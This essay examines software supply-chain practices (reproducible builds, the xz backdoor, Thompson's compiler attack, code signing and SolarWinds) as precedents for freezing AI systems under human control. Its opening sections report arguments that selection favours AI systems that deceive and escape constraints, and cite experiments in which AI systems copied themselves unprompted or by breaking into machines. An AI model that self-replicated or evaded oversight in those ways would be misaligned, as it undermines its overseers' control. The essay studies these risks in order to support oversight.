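# Reproducible builds, immutable infrastructure and change control as precedents for freezing AI systems

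## What freezing an AI system means

Freezing an AI system means holding it fixed after someone has approved it, so that any later change needs new approval. The idea appears in writing on AI risk, mostly with an argument taken from biology that if every copy of a system matches the approved one, no unapproved variant can arise and outgrow the rest.

Software engineers have kept systems fixed for decades, usually for more routine reasons, such as detecting tampering or keeping a thousand servers alike. They rebuild programs from source to check whether the results match bit for bit, sign their releases, design phones not to start altered software, replace servers instead of editing them, and submit each change to an airliner's flight software for renewed approval. Some of these practices have worked very well, and others have failed expensively. They are the closest thing to a track record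 for proposals to freeze AI.

### The parts of a deployed system

An AI system in use has at least five parts that someone could freeze. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, stored as a file. The software that runs the model loads that file, does the arithmetic and turns the results into text or actions. The system prompt is the instructions the operator places before every conversation. Memory is whatever the system saves in one session and reads in another. Tools are the outside programs the model can call, such as a web browser, a command line or a company's payment system.

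People who call a model frozen often mean only its weights, which can stay unchanged for months while the operator rewrites the prompt and the memory grows daily. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) lists what one AI agent (a model that carries out tasks over many steps) can pass on to the next: prompts, memories, adapters, tools, code and policies. An adapter is a small add-on file that alters what the main weights do, so two systems with the same weights file can act differently. Rana and Singh want developers of high-impact agents to keep lineage records for all of these parts. They cite a recent experiment in which an agent revised its own prompt, skills and memory during a single run.

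### Hash, signature and determinism

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into 64 characters. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba. The hash of "Hello", which differs by one bit in the computer's encoding, begins 185f8db3 and bears no resemblance to the first. Nobody knows a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash, so an operator who has recorded the hash of an approved weights file can check any copy by recomputing it. The operator can do this without understanding what the weights do, but a matching hash doesn't show whether the model is safe.

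A hash also doesn't show who published it, so an attacker who swaps the file may be able to swap the hash too. A digital signature ties the hash to a signer, who keeps one number private and publishes others that match it. In a toy version of RSA, an old and still common scheme, the public numbers are 33 and 3, the private number is 7, and the file's hash, shrunk for the example, is 4. The signer raises 4 to the seventh power, which gives 16,384, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, 16, as the signature. Anyone can check it with the public numbers by cubing 16, which gives 4,096, and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, the hash of the file. If someone alters the file so that its hash becomes 5, the check fails, and making a new signature that passes requires the private number. That number is easy to work out in this example, but nobody has shown a way to do it with the 600-digit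 numbers in real use.

A program is deterministic if running it on the same input always gives the same output. A program that sorts a list of names is deterministic, and one that prints the current time is not. Whether a language model is deterministic depends partly on how the software running it chooses each word. Suppose the weights give "yes" a probability of 0.6 as the next word and "no" a probability of 0.4. Software that always picks the likelier word will print "yes" every time. Software that draws at random in those proportions will print "no" in about four runs out of ten, from the same weights and the same question. Rounding in the chip's arithmetic can change the output even when the software always picks the likelier word. A matching hash and a valid signature therefore establish that two machines hold the same file, but not that they will produce the same answer.

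### Why exact copying should stop evolution

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection: individuals vary, later ones resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. These conditions don't mention genes, and Hendrycks argues that AI systems will meet all three. He argues that competition between companies and between armies will then favour systems that deceive, gather power and escape constraints, whatever their designers intended. He also expects that many AI generations could pass within minutes, compared with decades for one human generation.

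Blocking this requires removing variation, resemblance or differences in success. The last two look very hard to remove, which leaves variation. On Hendrycks's account, resemblance doesn't require exact copying, so even a model trained from scratch inherits something if the company reuses the architecture and the data. Differences in success come from customers and rivals, whom no developer controls.

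The idea is older than modern AI. In 2000 the Foresight Institute advised designers of self-copying molecular machines to keep any replicated information error free. It also advised them to encrypt any blueprint a machine carried, so that a single copying error would make the whole blueprint unusable. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, add a checksum, a simple relative of the hash, to halt construction whenever the instructions don't match it. *To evolve or not to evolve*, a proposal about self-replicating machines on the Moon, comes closer to AI because it combines error-correcting codes with fixed neural weights, so that the machines can neither mutate nor learn.

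### The Price equation

An equation by George Price, which Hendrycks cites because it contains no biology, makes the argument exact:

Δz̄ = [Cov(w, z) + E(w·Δz)] / w̄

Here z is any measurable trait, w is a system's success (how many copies of it exist in the next round for each one now), and a bar marks an average over the population. The left side is the change in the average trait over one round. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive when systems with more of the trait leave more copies. Δz is the difference in the trait between a system and its copies. The second term averages this difference, weighted by success, so it measures unfaithful copying.

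Let z be 1 for a variant that skips a slow safety check and 0 for a variant that runs it. The two start in equal numbers, so the average of z is 0.50. Customers like speed, so the variant that skips the check has a success w of 1.2, against 1.0 for the other, and the average success is 1.1. The covariance of w and z is the average of w·z, which is 0.6, minus the product of their averages, which is 0.55, or 0.05. Both variants copy faithfully, so the second term is zero. The average of z therefore rises by 0.05 divided by 1.1, or about 0.045, in one round, from 0.50 to about 0.545. After ten rounds at the same rates, without any retraining, 86% of the population skips the check.

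If every system is identical, the trait doesn't vary, so it cannot covary with success, even if some copies do much better than others. If copying is also faithful, the second term is zero too, and the average never changes.

In the first example, the population changed even though copying was perfect. Perfect copying removes only the second term. The first disappears only when there is a single variant or all variants do equally well. If a regulator approved twenty different models and froze each one, that would stop mutation, but selection among the twenty would continue.

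*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) compares how quickly populations adapt depending on whether and how their members' behaviour can change. In the slowest case, called Darwinian, each lineage's behaviour is fixed. The best-adapted lineage takes over, but this can take arbitrarily long if it starts out rare. Populations whose members learn and pass on what they learned adapt faster when the learning works well, and those whose members also generate and test variants of themselves adapt faster still. Freezing each lineage returns a population to the slowest case, which gives people more time to notice problems. Selection can then spread only behaviour that somebody has already approved.

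The same model can be used to calculate how much growth a lineage loses by staying fixed. Each member of a lineage takes one of two actions, and the environment rewards the first with some probability. A lineage grows fastest in the long run when the share of members taking the first action equals that probability. Suppose a lineage is frozen at an even split and the probability shifts to 0.8. By Lo and Zhao's formula, its typical growth factor per generation is then about 18% lower than that of a lineage that has adjusted. A developer who freezes a system while rivals do not can expect pressure to unfreeze it.

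The zero in the Price equation applies only to the trait that z stands for. A million agents with bitwise identical weights show no change in any trait of the weights, but they can still vary if z counts the notes in an agent's memory that recommend skipping the check. If operators start new agents from the memories of successful old ones, the new agents also inherit that trait. Freitas and Merkle quote a mechanical example from Chris Phoenix, another nanotechnology researcher, who warned that a robot arm with a construction error might build arms with the same error while the blueprint stays unchanged. A checksum on the blueprint would not detect that error.

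### How much the argument can bear

It is disputed whether AI systems evolve in any worrying sense. In *Evolvable AI*, published in April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" settings, in which people choose what counts as success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" settings, in which selection arises in the open and human control weakens. They think current development is drifting towards the second, and want governments to restrict replication and treat model variants as genetic material. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, reports their warning that imperfect control over reproduction will select most strongly for whatever escapes it, much as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. A freeze that stops 99 of every 100 variants would therefore leave a population of variants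 that it cannot stop.

The philosopher Maarten Boudry, in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, thinks this is premature. He argues that developers, customers and regulators choose which models survive, and mostly choose obedient ones, so the process is closer to dog breeding than to life in the wild. Chess programs have grown far stronger than any grandmaster without becoming harder to control. Even if some systems started to reproduce unsupervised, he expects a long contest like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue in *Reply to Boudry* that breeding can go wrong too, because people can judge a complex system only by its behaviour, and tests of behaviour may miss a rare catastrophic failure. They also cite experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, or by breaking into other machines, though they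 grant that evolution did not produce this behaviour.

The two camps agree on more than the titles suggest. *The Selfish Machine*, by Boudry and Simon Friederich, accepts that superintelligent systems reproducing without human supervision could be a grave danger, and Boudry supports the safety measures against self-replicating AI. The camps disagree over whether people still firmly control how these systems are copied and changed. Freezing is one way to keep that control, and it would have some value even if Boudry is right about everything else, since a safety test is weak evidence about a system that has changed since the test.

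If testing misses a rare fault and the operator then copies the approved system exactly, every copy has the fault. Hendrycks notes that farmers plant several strains so that one disease cannot destroy the whole crop. Exact copying gives up that protection, which counts against freezing.

### Four questions for every case

"Frozen" on its own says very little, then. A claim that someone has frozen a system needs four answers before anyone can judge it, and the same four apply to a games console, a bank's servers and a language model:

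1. What is held fixed: the source code, the artifact that runs, the weights, the whole machine?
2. How does the arrangement block a deviation, or detect it afterwards?
3. Who may authorise a change?
4. What stays free to vary?

The cases from ordinary software come before the learned models, because software engineers have had decades to find out where their answers were wrong.

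## How Debian checks that software matches its source

A matching hash shows that a copy is the same as the approved file, but not where the approved file came from. People who review a program mostly read its source code, the text that programmers write. Computers run a binary, a file of machine instructions that a compiler and other tools produce from that text. Checking a binary by eye is slow even for specialists. An attacker who controls the computer that compiles the program can add malicious code to the binary without changing the source. If the publisher then signs that binary, as the software company SolarWinds did in 2020, the hash and the signature are both valid.

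Debian, a free operating system that volunteers maintain, has worked on this problem for more than a decade. It distributes tens of thousands of programs as packages. Anyone can read the source, but most users install binaries that Debian's servers have compiled. In *reproduce.debian.net*, a talk to Debian developers, Levsen (2026) remarked that no one, not even the people who build the binaries, really knows how they correspond to the source.

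Debian uses reproducible builds, in which anyone who compiles the same source in the same environment with the same instructions gets a bit-for-bit identical artifact. Anyone who doubts a package can rebuild it and compare hashes. Levsen adds that a reproducible build does not make insecure software secure.

### Recording, rebuilding and comparing

When a Debian server compiles a package, it also writes a .buildinfo text file. This file records the source version, the hashes of the finished binaries, and the exact version of every package installed for the build. The package versions matter most, because a slightly newer compiler may translate the same source into different instructions.

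A rebuilder is a separate computer, preferably under someone else's control, that repeats the build. It reads the .buildinfo file, fetches the package versions listed there from an archive of old Debian packages, and sets up a minimal system with them. It then compiles the source on that system and compares the result with the file on Debian's download server. If the two differ, a program called diffoscope unpacks both, layer by layer, until it finds the difference, which may be a single date in a manual page.

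Debian runs two versions of this test, and people often confuse them. The older service compiles each package twice under deliberately different conditions to provoke mismatches. The newer one, reproduce.debian.net, dates from 2024 and tries to recreate the files that users download. Reproducible Builds (2026), the project that coordinates this work across many systems, pointed out in its May report that only a comparison with the shipped files can reveal a compromised build server. Some developers nonetheless call the newer test easy because it copies the original conditions.

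Most mismatches are innocent. On Levsen's slide of common causes the word "timestamps" appears six times, followed by build paths and "all the rest". The usual culprits have well-known fixes:

- **Timestamps.** A tool writes the current time into its output, so two builds a minute apart differ. Developers fix this with a setting, SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, that gives the tools a fixed date to use in place of the clock.
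- **Build paths.** A compiler may record the folder it worked in, so a build in one person's home directory differs from a build in another's. Rebuilders can use the same folder, or developers can have the compiler write a neutral name.
- **File order.** Some build scripts combine files in whatever order the disk lists them, which varies between machines. Sorting the list first removes the difference. Lamb (2025), in *Reproducible Builds in August 2025*, describes this fault in a Debian package called duperemove, where the sort also had to ignore the computer's language settings.

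Builds can also vary for stranger reasons. In March 2022, Reproducible Builds (2022) noted that the build of GNU Hello, a demonstration program that prints a greeting, varied depending on whether the moon was full.

One matching rebuild is useful mainly to whoever ran it. Other people need several rebuilders they have reason to trust, and software that checks with them before installing anything. In November 2025, Reproducible Builds (2025) announced the first release of repro-threshold, which lets users require confirmation from a given number of chosen rebuilders. The following June, Reproducible Builds (2026) described a demonstration that requests a signed attestation from two rebuilders before each download. It refuses the installation if any package the program depends on has failed the test.

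Suppose an attacker has a 0.05 probability of having compromised each of three builders, independently of the others. The probability that all three are compromised is 0.05³, or 0.000125 (one in 8,000). A user who accepts agreement between any two of the three faces a larger risk of 0.00725, or about one in 138. If all three builders use the same compiler, their failures are no longer independent. If there is a 0.01 probability that an attacker has tampered with that compiler, the probability that all three produce the same malicious file is at least 0.01, which is 80 times the original figure. Adding more builders with the same compiler barely changes that risk.

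### From 24% to a gate

Programmers had compared builds this way long before Debian did. Gilmore (2022), in *Call for real-world scenarios prevented by RB practices*, recalls that his company, Cygnus Support, tested the GNU compilers in the 1990s by building hundreds or thousands of programs on different kinds of computer until the binaries were identical bit for bit. Where a file format required a timestamp, the engineers set it to zero.

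Debian's effort began in 2013. *Never Mind the Checkboxes, Here's Reproducible Builds!* (Cascadian and Lamb, 2025) credits a series of disclosures about global surveillance with prompting it. According to *reproducible builds in language package managers* (2026), 24% of packages were reproducible in the first mass rebuild, in September 2013. The figure rose to 67% by January 2014 because developers had fixed Debian's packaging tool and a few common helper programs, which improved the packages that used them all at once.

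Progress on the rest was much slower. On the older test, Levsen's figures put reproducibility at 93.2% for the 2017 release and 96.9% for the 2023 release. By May 2026 contributors had fixed 4,347 reproducibility bugs, and another 262 patches were waiting. Throughout this time reproducibility was a recommendation, so maintainers could ignore it without penalty.

That changed on 9 May 2026. New Debian packages first enter a collection called unstable. If they pass certain checks, a program moves them into another collection, called testing, which eventually becomes the next stable release. In *bits from the release team* (Gevers, 2026), the team announced that the program now blocks new packages that the rebuilders cannot reproduce and existing packages that used to be reproducible but no longer are.

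Debian's rule is narrower than headlines about mandatory reproducibility suggested. Debian doesn't yet treat a failure to reproduce as serious enough to remove packages that were already in testing and had never been reproducible. Gevers wrote in a follow-up message that maintainers can ask for an exception if they explain why they can't fix the problem. The release team can also exempt a class of packages, as it did at first for installer components, or ignore the results for some types of processor.

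These were the rates at the time for the next release, codenamed forky. Architecture-independent packages, such as documentation and many scripts, are the same file on every computer.

| Processor type | Reproduced | Source packages failing |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture-independent | 98.3% | 419 |
| amd64 (most PCs and servers) | 97.2% | 512 |
| arm64 | 97.7% | 408 |
| armhf | 97.1% | 507 |
| i386 | 97.0% | 523 |
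| riscv64 | 91.6% | 338 |
| ppc64el | 91.1% | 531 |

Security updates for the current stable release did worse, at 82.7% on amd64. Only 15 source packages were failing, so a few packages can change the percentage a lot. But users install these updates most urgently, and the updates don't pass through the gate.

Levsen thinks "100% reproducible is a political decision and nothing technical." Debian could declare every unreproducible package a violation of its policy and keep a shrinking list of exemptions for those it can't do without. Gevers is a little less sure and expects some exceptions to remain. A 97% rate is still a practical problem for anyone who wants to allow only reproducible packages on their own computer. Levsen showed a check of one computer on which 60 of 2,268 installed packages had failed, and a strict installer would have refused all 60.

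The figures have kept improving since. In June, Reproducible Builds reported that a basic Debian unstable image for containers (small packaged systems that share one machine) had become 100% reproducible. Debian's installer could also be reproduced for the first time.

### Nix and the package registries

Debian is strict about what it accepts, so its reproducibility rates might not carry over to a looser collection. Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025), in *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, tested this on Nix, which had about 100,000 packages in 2024. A Nix package is a recipe that lists its inputs, and Nix follows the recipe in a closed environment that blocks access to undeclared tools.

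The researchers took 17 snapshots of the collection, about four months apart, from July 2017 to April 2023. They rebuilt 709,816 packages, which took 14,296 hours of computing, and compared each result with the binary that Nix had published at the time. More than 99% still compiled. Apart from one bad snapshot, the share of identical results ranged from 69 to 91% and tended to rise over time. Reproducible Builds reported in June 2026 that a longer study by the same three researchers found a share of up to 93% for 2024.

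The bad snapshot, from June 2020, shows that a change to a shared tool can undo years of work as quickly as such changes produced Debian's early gains. An update to pip, the standard installer for Python packages, had changed how it compiled Python files, and the reproducible share of Python packages fell to 6%. By April 2023 the share had risen to 98%.

Much of the improvement was also unintentional. When Malka and colleagues examined 100 changes that had made a package reproducible, 93 showed no sign that anyone was trying to achieve this, and 76 were routine updates. Later changes can accidentally make such packages unreproducible again, which is a good reason for Debian to block regressions even while it tolerates old failures.

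The remaining failures were harder to explain. Among packages whose differences the researchers could analyse, 14.8% contained a build date. Three other causes that a program could recognise, such as details of the machine, raised the total to only 19.7%. Each rebuild also used compilers and libraries that Nix had already published. If one of those compilers had been malicious, the rebuilt files would still have matched, and the study would not have detected the problem.

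Debian and Nix both compile packages on their own servers, so they can record how they did it. The registries that serve particular programming languages mostly can't, because authors compile packages wherever they like and upload the result. In August 2026 Solarin, Kalu and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducibility is Not Enough*, tried to rebuild 34,005 packages from four of them: Crates.io for Rust, npm for JavaScript, PyPI for Python and RubyGems for Ruby. They used only what an outsider could find in the registry, the package and its public source repository. They then sorted the possible outcomes into four levels of equivalence:

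1. *Byte-identical:* the published and rebuilt files match in every bit.
2. *Content-identical:* the archives hold the same files, and only packaging details such as timestamps or file order differ.
3. *Code-identical:* the differences lie in material that doesn't run, such as documentation or generated metadata.
4. *Behaviourally equivalent:* the code itself differs, but analysis shows that the program does the same thing.

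Solarin and colleagues measured the first three levels but not the fourth, behaviour. They argue that the analysis needed for an arbitrary package may be unavailable, incomplete or unsound. An unsound analysis could declare two programs equivalent when they are not. No procedure can determine whether two programs are equivalent for every possible pair. Most people who talk about freezing an AI system want to hold its behaviour fixed, but these experienced researchers didn't try to check behaviour even for ordinary software.

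Among packages without a provenance record (a signed note of which source and which automated build produced the file), the team could complete a rebuild for 75% on Crates.io but only 49% on PyPI. Of the completed rebuilds, 87% on Crates.io matched at one of the first three levels, compared with 53% on npm.

The main obstacle for outsiders was missing information, above all about which version of the source the author had used. Unpredictable compilers rarely caused mismatches. When the team built a package twice on its own equipment, the two results were byte-identical in at least 93% of cases in every registry. Even with the right source, a missing detail could prevent a match. The original build of tidesurf, a Python package, used version 3.2.3 of one tool, but the rebuild used version 3.2.6, which generated different code.

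Packages with provenance records verified far more often than packages without them. But when Solarin and colleagues compared rebuilds that used the record with rebuilds of the same packages that ignored it, the record added at most 3.6 percentage points. Most of the advantage came from the habits of the projects that publish such records. If a registry made the records compulsory, its verification rate should therefore rise much less than the raw comparison suggests.

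These rates could be too low, because a better verifier might reproduce more packages, or too high, because the team excluded every package without a link to public source, which was between 15 and 42% of each registry.

Researchers disagree about how far to relax the standard. Malka and colleagues think their results may make relaxation unnecessary, since a large general collection can reach 90% without it. Solarin and colleagues consider byte identity too crude for the registries. *No Snake Oil*, a study of 12,180 popular Python releases summarised in the July report from Reproducible Builds (2026), supports this view. Two automated systems reproduced 15.4% and 19.1% of the published files exactly. A tool that strips out differences it can explain then accepted 60.2% and 78.9% of the rebuilds that had used equivalent source.

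Both sides have a point, and the difference lies mostly in who runs the build. But every rule that lets a checker ignore a difference also gives an attacker a place to hide a change. Comparing hashes requires no such rules, so nobody has to judge which differences are harmless. Solarin and colleagues treat a match at the third level as evidence that a package came from its source, but not as proof that the ignored differences are safe.

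### What happens to old builds

A package that was reproducible when it was released may not be reproducible five years later. Researchers could measure this on F-Droid, an app store for open-source Android software, because it has tested its apps and kept the results since 2018. In *Understanding Build Reproducibility in the F-Droid Ecosystem*, Nanni, Malka and colleagues (2026) tried to rebuild 18,904 app versions that had once passed.

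F-Droid had kept no explicit record of the system on which it built each app. The researchers inferred it from the publication date, recreated four generations of the build server and repaired old scripts. With these recreated servers and repairs, 83.7% of the versions still compiled. Of those, 94% were identical to the original, so roughly 79% of the versions that had once been reproducible still were.

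Missing dependencies, which are outside components that the build could no longer download, caused about 76% of the failures. In another 10%, the app's own source had disappeared. The compilers still worked well. The Nix study found almost no failures of this kind, but its rebuilds used a central store that had kept copies of the inputs. An organisation that wants to check a frozen artifact years later has to archive everything that went into it, including other people's files.

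In May 2026, a developer noticed that an Arch Linux service listed grep, a common search program, as reproducible, although the developer's own rebuild had failed. The build fetched translations from a remote site, so the result depended on what the site held that day. The developer suggested retesting packages at growing intervals even after they pass.

### Whether rebuilding has caught an attack

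All this work rests on the expectation that someone will eventually find an attack by rebuilding a package. In *Call for real-world scenarios prevented by RB practices*, Lamb (March 2022) asked the project's mailing list whether this had ever happened. He was a leading contributor and had good reason to hope that it had.

The replies described many useful discoveries, but no attacks. Wiedemann, who works on the openSUSE system, had found corrupted data in packages and faults that could have crashed programs on older computers. Purdie, from the Yocto Project, which builds systems for embedded devices, had found programs whose configuration depended on whether the build machine had a mail program installed. Boutemy reported that a release manager's build process had written the passphrase for a private signing key into a public download. Gilmore's team had compared compilers bit for bit in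 the 1990s and found only "poorly debugged code and unportable code".

Shearer had looked for such cases himself and found them rare. He compared the effort to the Y2K repairs, which improved a great deal of software, though nobody could prove that they had prevented a disaster. He saw no evidence that would lead him to introduce the practice into an organisation.

Wheeler answered that attackers choose the easiest route. Most still exploit ordinary bugs in running systems, so projects with many such bugs should fix those first. As projects improve, attackers turn to the channels that distribute software and then to the computers that build it. The SolarWinds attackers had already reached the build computers, and Wheeler regards independent rebuilding as the main strong defence against such attacks. He agreed with Shearer that reproducibility alone is a poor goal for most projects, since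 a build can match its source even when the source is bad.

The closest thing to a later catch came in August 2025, when a developer of Tails, a privacy-focused operating system, was tracing why one of its files had stopped being reproducible. The file came from AppArmor, a Linux component that limits what each program may do. According to Lamb's report for that month, the mismatch exposed a security bug in which the permissions AppArmor applied didn't always match the written policy. The bug was serious, but it was a coding mistake rather than something an attacker had planted.

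The public record still seems to contain no attack that a rebuild caught. This is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because until 2024 Debian's main test compiled packages twice in its own laboratory and never checked the files that users downloaded, so it could not have exposed a compromised build server. Attackers may also have avoided targets where someone might rebuild the files, though nobody can measure how often this happened. Reproducible builds have proved useful for finding bugs. The argument that they also help against attackers is sound, but there is very little field evidence for it.

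### The xz backdoor

An ordinary rebuild would not have detected the backdoor in xz, a compression program that most Linux systems include. Over about three years, someone using the name Jia Tan gained the trust of xz's maintainer, obtained the right to publish releases, and planted the backdoor in versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1. On affected systems, anyone with a particular secret key could have run commands through ssh, the standard program for logging in to a remote computer. In March 2024 Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, noticed that ssh had become half a second slower and traced the delay to xz.

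Malka (2025) explains in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that the malicious machine code sat in the project's public repository, disguised as compressed test files. It did nothing without a script to extract it and insert it into the build. That script appeared only in the release archive, the bundle of source files that Jia Tan prepared, signed and uploaded for each version. Many Linux distributions compile from that archive, but reviewers tend to read the repository.

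Anyone who rebuilt xz from the same archive would have produced the same backdoored binary, so the hashes would have matched. Debian's rebuilders confirm that a binary came from a particular source, and in this case the source was malicious.

Comparing the release archive directly with the repository raises too many false alarms, because maintainers often add generated files to a release, such as manual pages and configuration scripts, to spare others the work of producing them. Malka proposed comparing the compiled binaries instead. A distribution would compile xz once from the release archive and once from an automatic copy of the repository. If the extra files are harmless, the two binaries should be identical.

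Malka tried this on the real backdoored version, and the binaries matched because the malicious script checked what kind of system it was on and stayed inactive on NixOS, the operating system built around Nix. When he changed a setting so that the script activated, the binaries no longer matched. One copy of the library was 210 kilobytes, and the other was 258 kilobytes and contained an extra function that analysts had already linked to the attack.

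Malka acknowledges that the check detects only changes that affect the binary on the system doing the checking, so NixOS would have missed the backdoor as it shipped. The check also requires the package to be reproducible. xz was reproducible in all 17 of the Nix snapshots, but gcc, the main compiler, was not from 2017 to 2021. Finally, the check works only if part of the attack is in the archive but not in the repository. Jia Tan could write to both, and if the whole attack had gone into the repository, the two builds would have matched.

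Others have worked on the same gap from the source side. In December 2025, Reproducible Builds (2025) described orig-check, a service that looks for Debian source packages that differ from what the original developers released. The July 2026 report includes a study of 2,984 Python packages in which researchers matched each release to the exact point in the project's history that it came from. The usual method, relying on version labels, failed for 15% of packages and would have left auditors with more than 10 million changes to read. Matching by content cut that to under 65,000. People would still have to read those changes, and Jia Tan's looked harmless to those who saw them.

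### Thompson's compiler and Wheeler's reply

An attacker can also compromise software while leaving every source file clean. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described how in his 1984 Turing Award lecture.

Thompson's attack starts with a compiler that contains two hidden rules. When it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a secret password that always works. When it compiles a new version of the compiler, it adds both rules to the result. The attacker compiles the rules into a binary once, then deletes them from the source. Since programmers normally use the existing compiler to build the next one, each new compiler inherits the rules, and nobody who reads the source will find them. The faulty robot arm in the nanotechnology literature is similar, because it builds more faulty arms from a perfect blueprint.

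Rebuilding doesn't help if every rebuilder uses the same tampered compiler, as in the example of the three builders. A hundred independent rebuilders would all produce the same malicious file.

Wheeler's reply is a method called diverse double-compiling, which brings in a second compiler from a different origin. Suppose a team suspects its usual compiler and has the clean source for it. The check takes three steps:

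1. The team compiles the suspect compiler's source with the second compiler. The result is a working version of the suspect compiler, though its machine code looks different, because the two compilers translate in different ways.
2. The team uses this new version to compile the same source again.
3. The team compares the outcome, bit for bit, with what the suspect compiler produces when it compiles its own source.

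If the suspect compiler is clean, both files come from compilers that implement the same source code, so they should be identical. If it contains Thompson's hidden rules, its own output will contain them but the output from step 2 won't, so the files won't match. The second compiler can be slow and old, as long as it translates this one source correctly and doesn't contain the same hidden rules. An attacker would have to corrupt two unrelated compilers in a coordinated way to beat the check.

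The method works only if compiling is deterministic, since otherwise the files would differ even if nobody had tampered with them. In the 2022 discussion, Wheeler said the method was not a huge step once developers had made their compilers reproducible. Making them reproducible took some time, as gcc's record in the Nix snapshots shows.

A related approach avoids trusting any large existing compiler. In the same discussion, jeremiah described starting with less than a kilobyte of machine code, small enough for a person to check by hand, and building a series of increasingly capable tools, ending with gcc. Reproducible Builds (2026) reported in February on a master's thesis by Laurent Huberdeau, who wrote a C compiler that needs only readable text and any standard command shell to start. Either approach can supply the independent compiler that Wheeler's method needs.

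Wheeler thinks attackers could still get around these defences, for example by tampering with the hardware or threatening a programmer's family. He would consider the defences a success if they forced attackers to use such methods, because these are often harder to carry out and don't spread to thousands of machines as easily as a bad compiler.

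## How signed malware tested Windows code signing

Most people who install commercial software can't rebuild it to check for tampering, because the publisher keeps the source code secret. Windows users rely on code signing instead. Criminals and spies have been getting malicious software signed since at least 2003, and researchers' counts of it are good evidence of how well signatures keep unwanted software out.

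### From certificate authority to Windows

Anyone can generate a pair of signing keys and claim to be Microsoft, so companies called certificate authorities, such as DigiCert and Sectigo, verify who holds a key. A developer sends the authority a public key and evidence of identity. The authority checks that evidence against sources such as company registers, then issues a certificate, which is a file containing the developer's name, public key and an expiry date. The authority signs the certificate with its own key.

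The developer signs the program's hash and ships the program with the signature and the certificate. On the user's computer, Windows checks the developer's signature and the authority's signature on the certificate. That authority may hold a certificate from another authority, so Windows follows the chain until it reaches a root certificate that it already accepts. In 2017, Windows 10 came with 28 root certificates for code signing, belonging to 14 authorities (Kim, Kwon and Dumitras, *Certified Malware*, 2017). Any authority can vouch for any publisher, so one careless authority weakens the whole system.

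If the checks succeed, Windows shows the publisher's name as verified. If they fail, it warns that the publisher is unknown. The user can usually continue despite the warning, whereas a phone or games console may refuse to start altered software.

A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. It doesn't show that the program is safe, because the certificate authority checks the developer's identity and normally never sees the program. Likewise, a signature on a weights file wouldn't show that the model is safe. Signing also doesn't hold a program to one approved version. A developer can sign a thousand different programs with one certificate, and can approve changes to them without asking anybody.

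### Timestamps and revocation

Certificates typically last between one and three years, but people use programs for much longer. To keep a program's signature valid after the certificate expires, the developer sends the program's hash to a timestamping authority, which adds the current time and signs both together. This shows that the developer signed the program while the certificate was valid, and Windows then accepts the signature indefinitely. A program signed in 2015 with a one-year certificate can still pass the check today.

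Old malware can get the same benefit, so authorities also need a way to revoke certificates. An authority does this by publishing a signed list of certificates it no longer vouches for, or by running a server that answers queries about them. Each revocation has an effective date. Windows rejects signatures made after that date but still accepts earlier ones that have a timestamp.

Choosing the revocation date can be difficult. Suppose a company gets a one-year certificate on 1 January, a thief copies its key and signs malware on 10 May, and the certificate authority finds out on 1 August. If the authority revokes the certificate from 1 August, the malware still passes. If it backdates the revocation to 10 May, the malware fails, but so does every legitimate program the company has signed since then. If it can't tell when the theft happened, the safest choice is 1 January, which invalidates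 every program signed with the certificate.

Stuxnet, a worm discovered in 2010, forced this choice. Its makers had signed it with a key stolen from the chip company Realtek. In Kim and colleagues' reconstruction, the authority backdated the revocation to the day of the malicious signature, which also invalidated the legitimate programs Realtek signed afterwards.

### SolarWinds

SolarWinds sells Orion, a program that businesses and government agencies use to manage their networks. Attackers whom the US government later identified as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service broke into the company's systems. SolarWinds' *An Investigative Update of the Cyberattack* reports that the attackers tampered with the build system so that it inserted a backdoor whenever it compiled Orion, and left the source code repository unchanged. After a trial run in October 2019, the backdoor went out in versions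 released between March and June 2020.

SolarWinds then signed those versions itself. Microsoft's *Analyzing Solorigate* explains that the attackers probably inserted almost 4,000 lines of code before the final stages of the build, which include signing. CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies*, an alert from the US cybersecurity agency, confirms that the malicious file carried a signature from the company's legitimate certificate. The signature check worked correctly, because the file did come from SolarWinds and nobody had altered it after it was signed.

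Up to 18,000 customers downloaded an affected version. SolarWinds later estimated that the attackers had hacked fewer than 100 of them, though news reports sometimes gave 18,000 as the number of victims. Some customers never installed the update, and others ran it on servers without internet access. The company based its estimate partly on a sample of internet records and had an obvious interest in keeping it low. But the *Joint Statement* by the FBI, CISA, ODNI and NSA (2021) also described the number of customers with further intrusions as "much smaller" than 18,000. The attackers gained access to the networks of nine federal agencies, according to House Oversight Democrats (2022).

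According to *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021), from GAO, the US Congress's audit office, most customers escaped because the attackers chose a few valuable targets for espionage, so signing doesn't explain their escape. FireEye, a security company, uncovered the attack, which signature checks had not exposed. It detected an intrusion in its own systems in November 2020 and later told SolarWinds that Orion was compromised.

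An independent rebuild from the clean repository could have exposed the backdoor much earlier, because the result would not have matched the released file. But this check would have required Orion's build to be reproducible, and in practice only SolarWinds had the source code needed to do it. The company has since adopted a version of the check, in which it builds its software in three separate environments, each with different credentials, and compares the results.

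Revoking the certificate also created work for SolarWinds and its customers, because the company had used it to sign many other products that showed no evidence of the backdoor. The certificate authority revoked it on 8 March 2021, almost three months after the US government ordered agencies to disconnect Orion. SolarWinds (2021) told customers that it had rebuilt, re-signed and re-released all of those products, and that customers had to upgrade or reinstall. Windows would refuse new installations of the old files. Copies already installed might keep running or stop, depending on the customer's security software.

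### Counting signed malware

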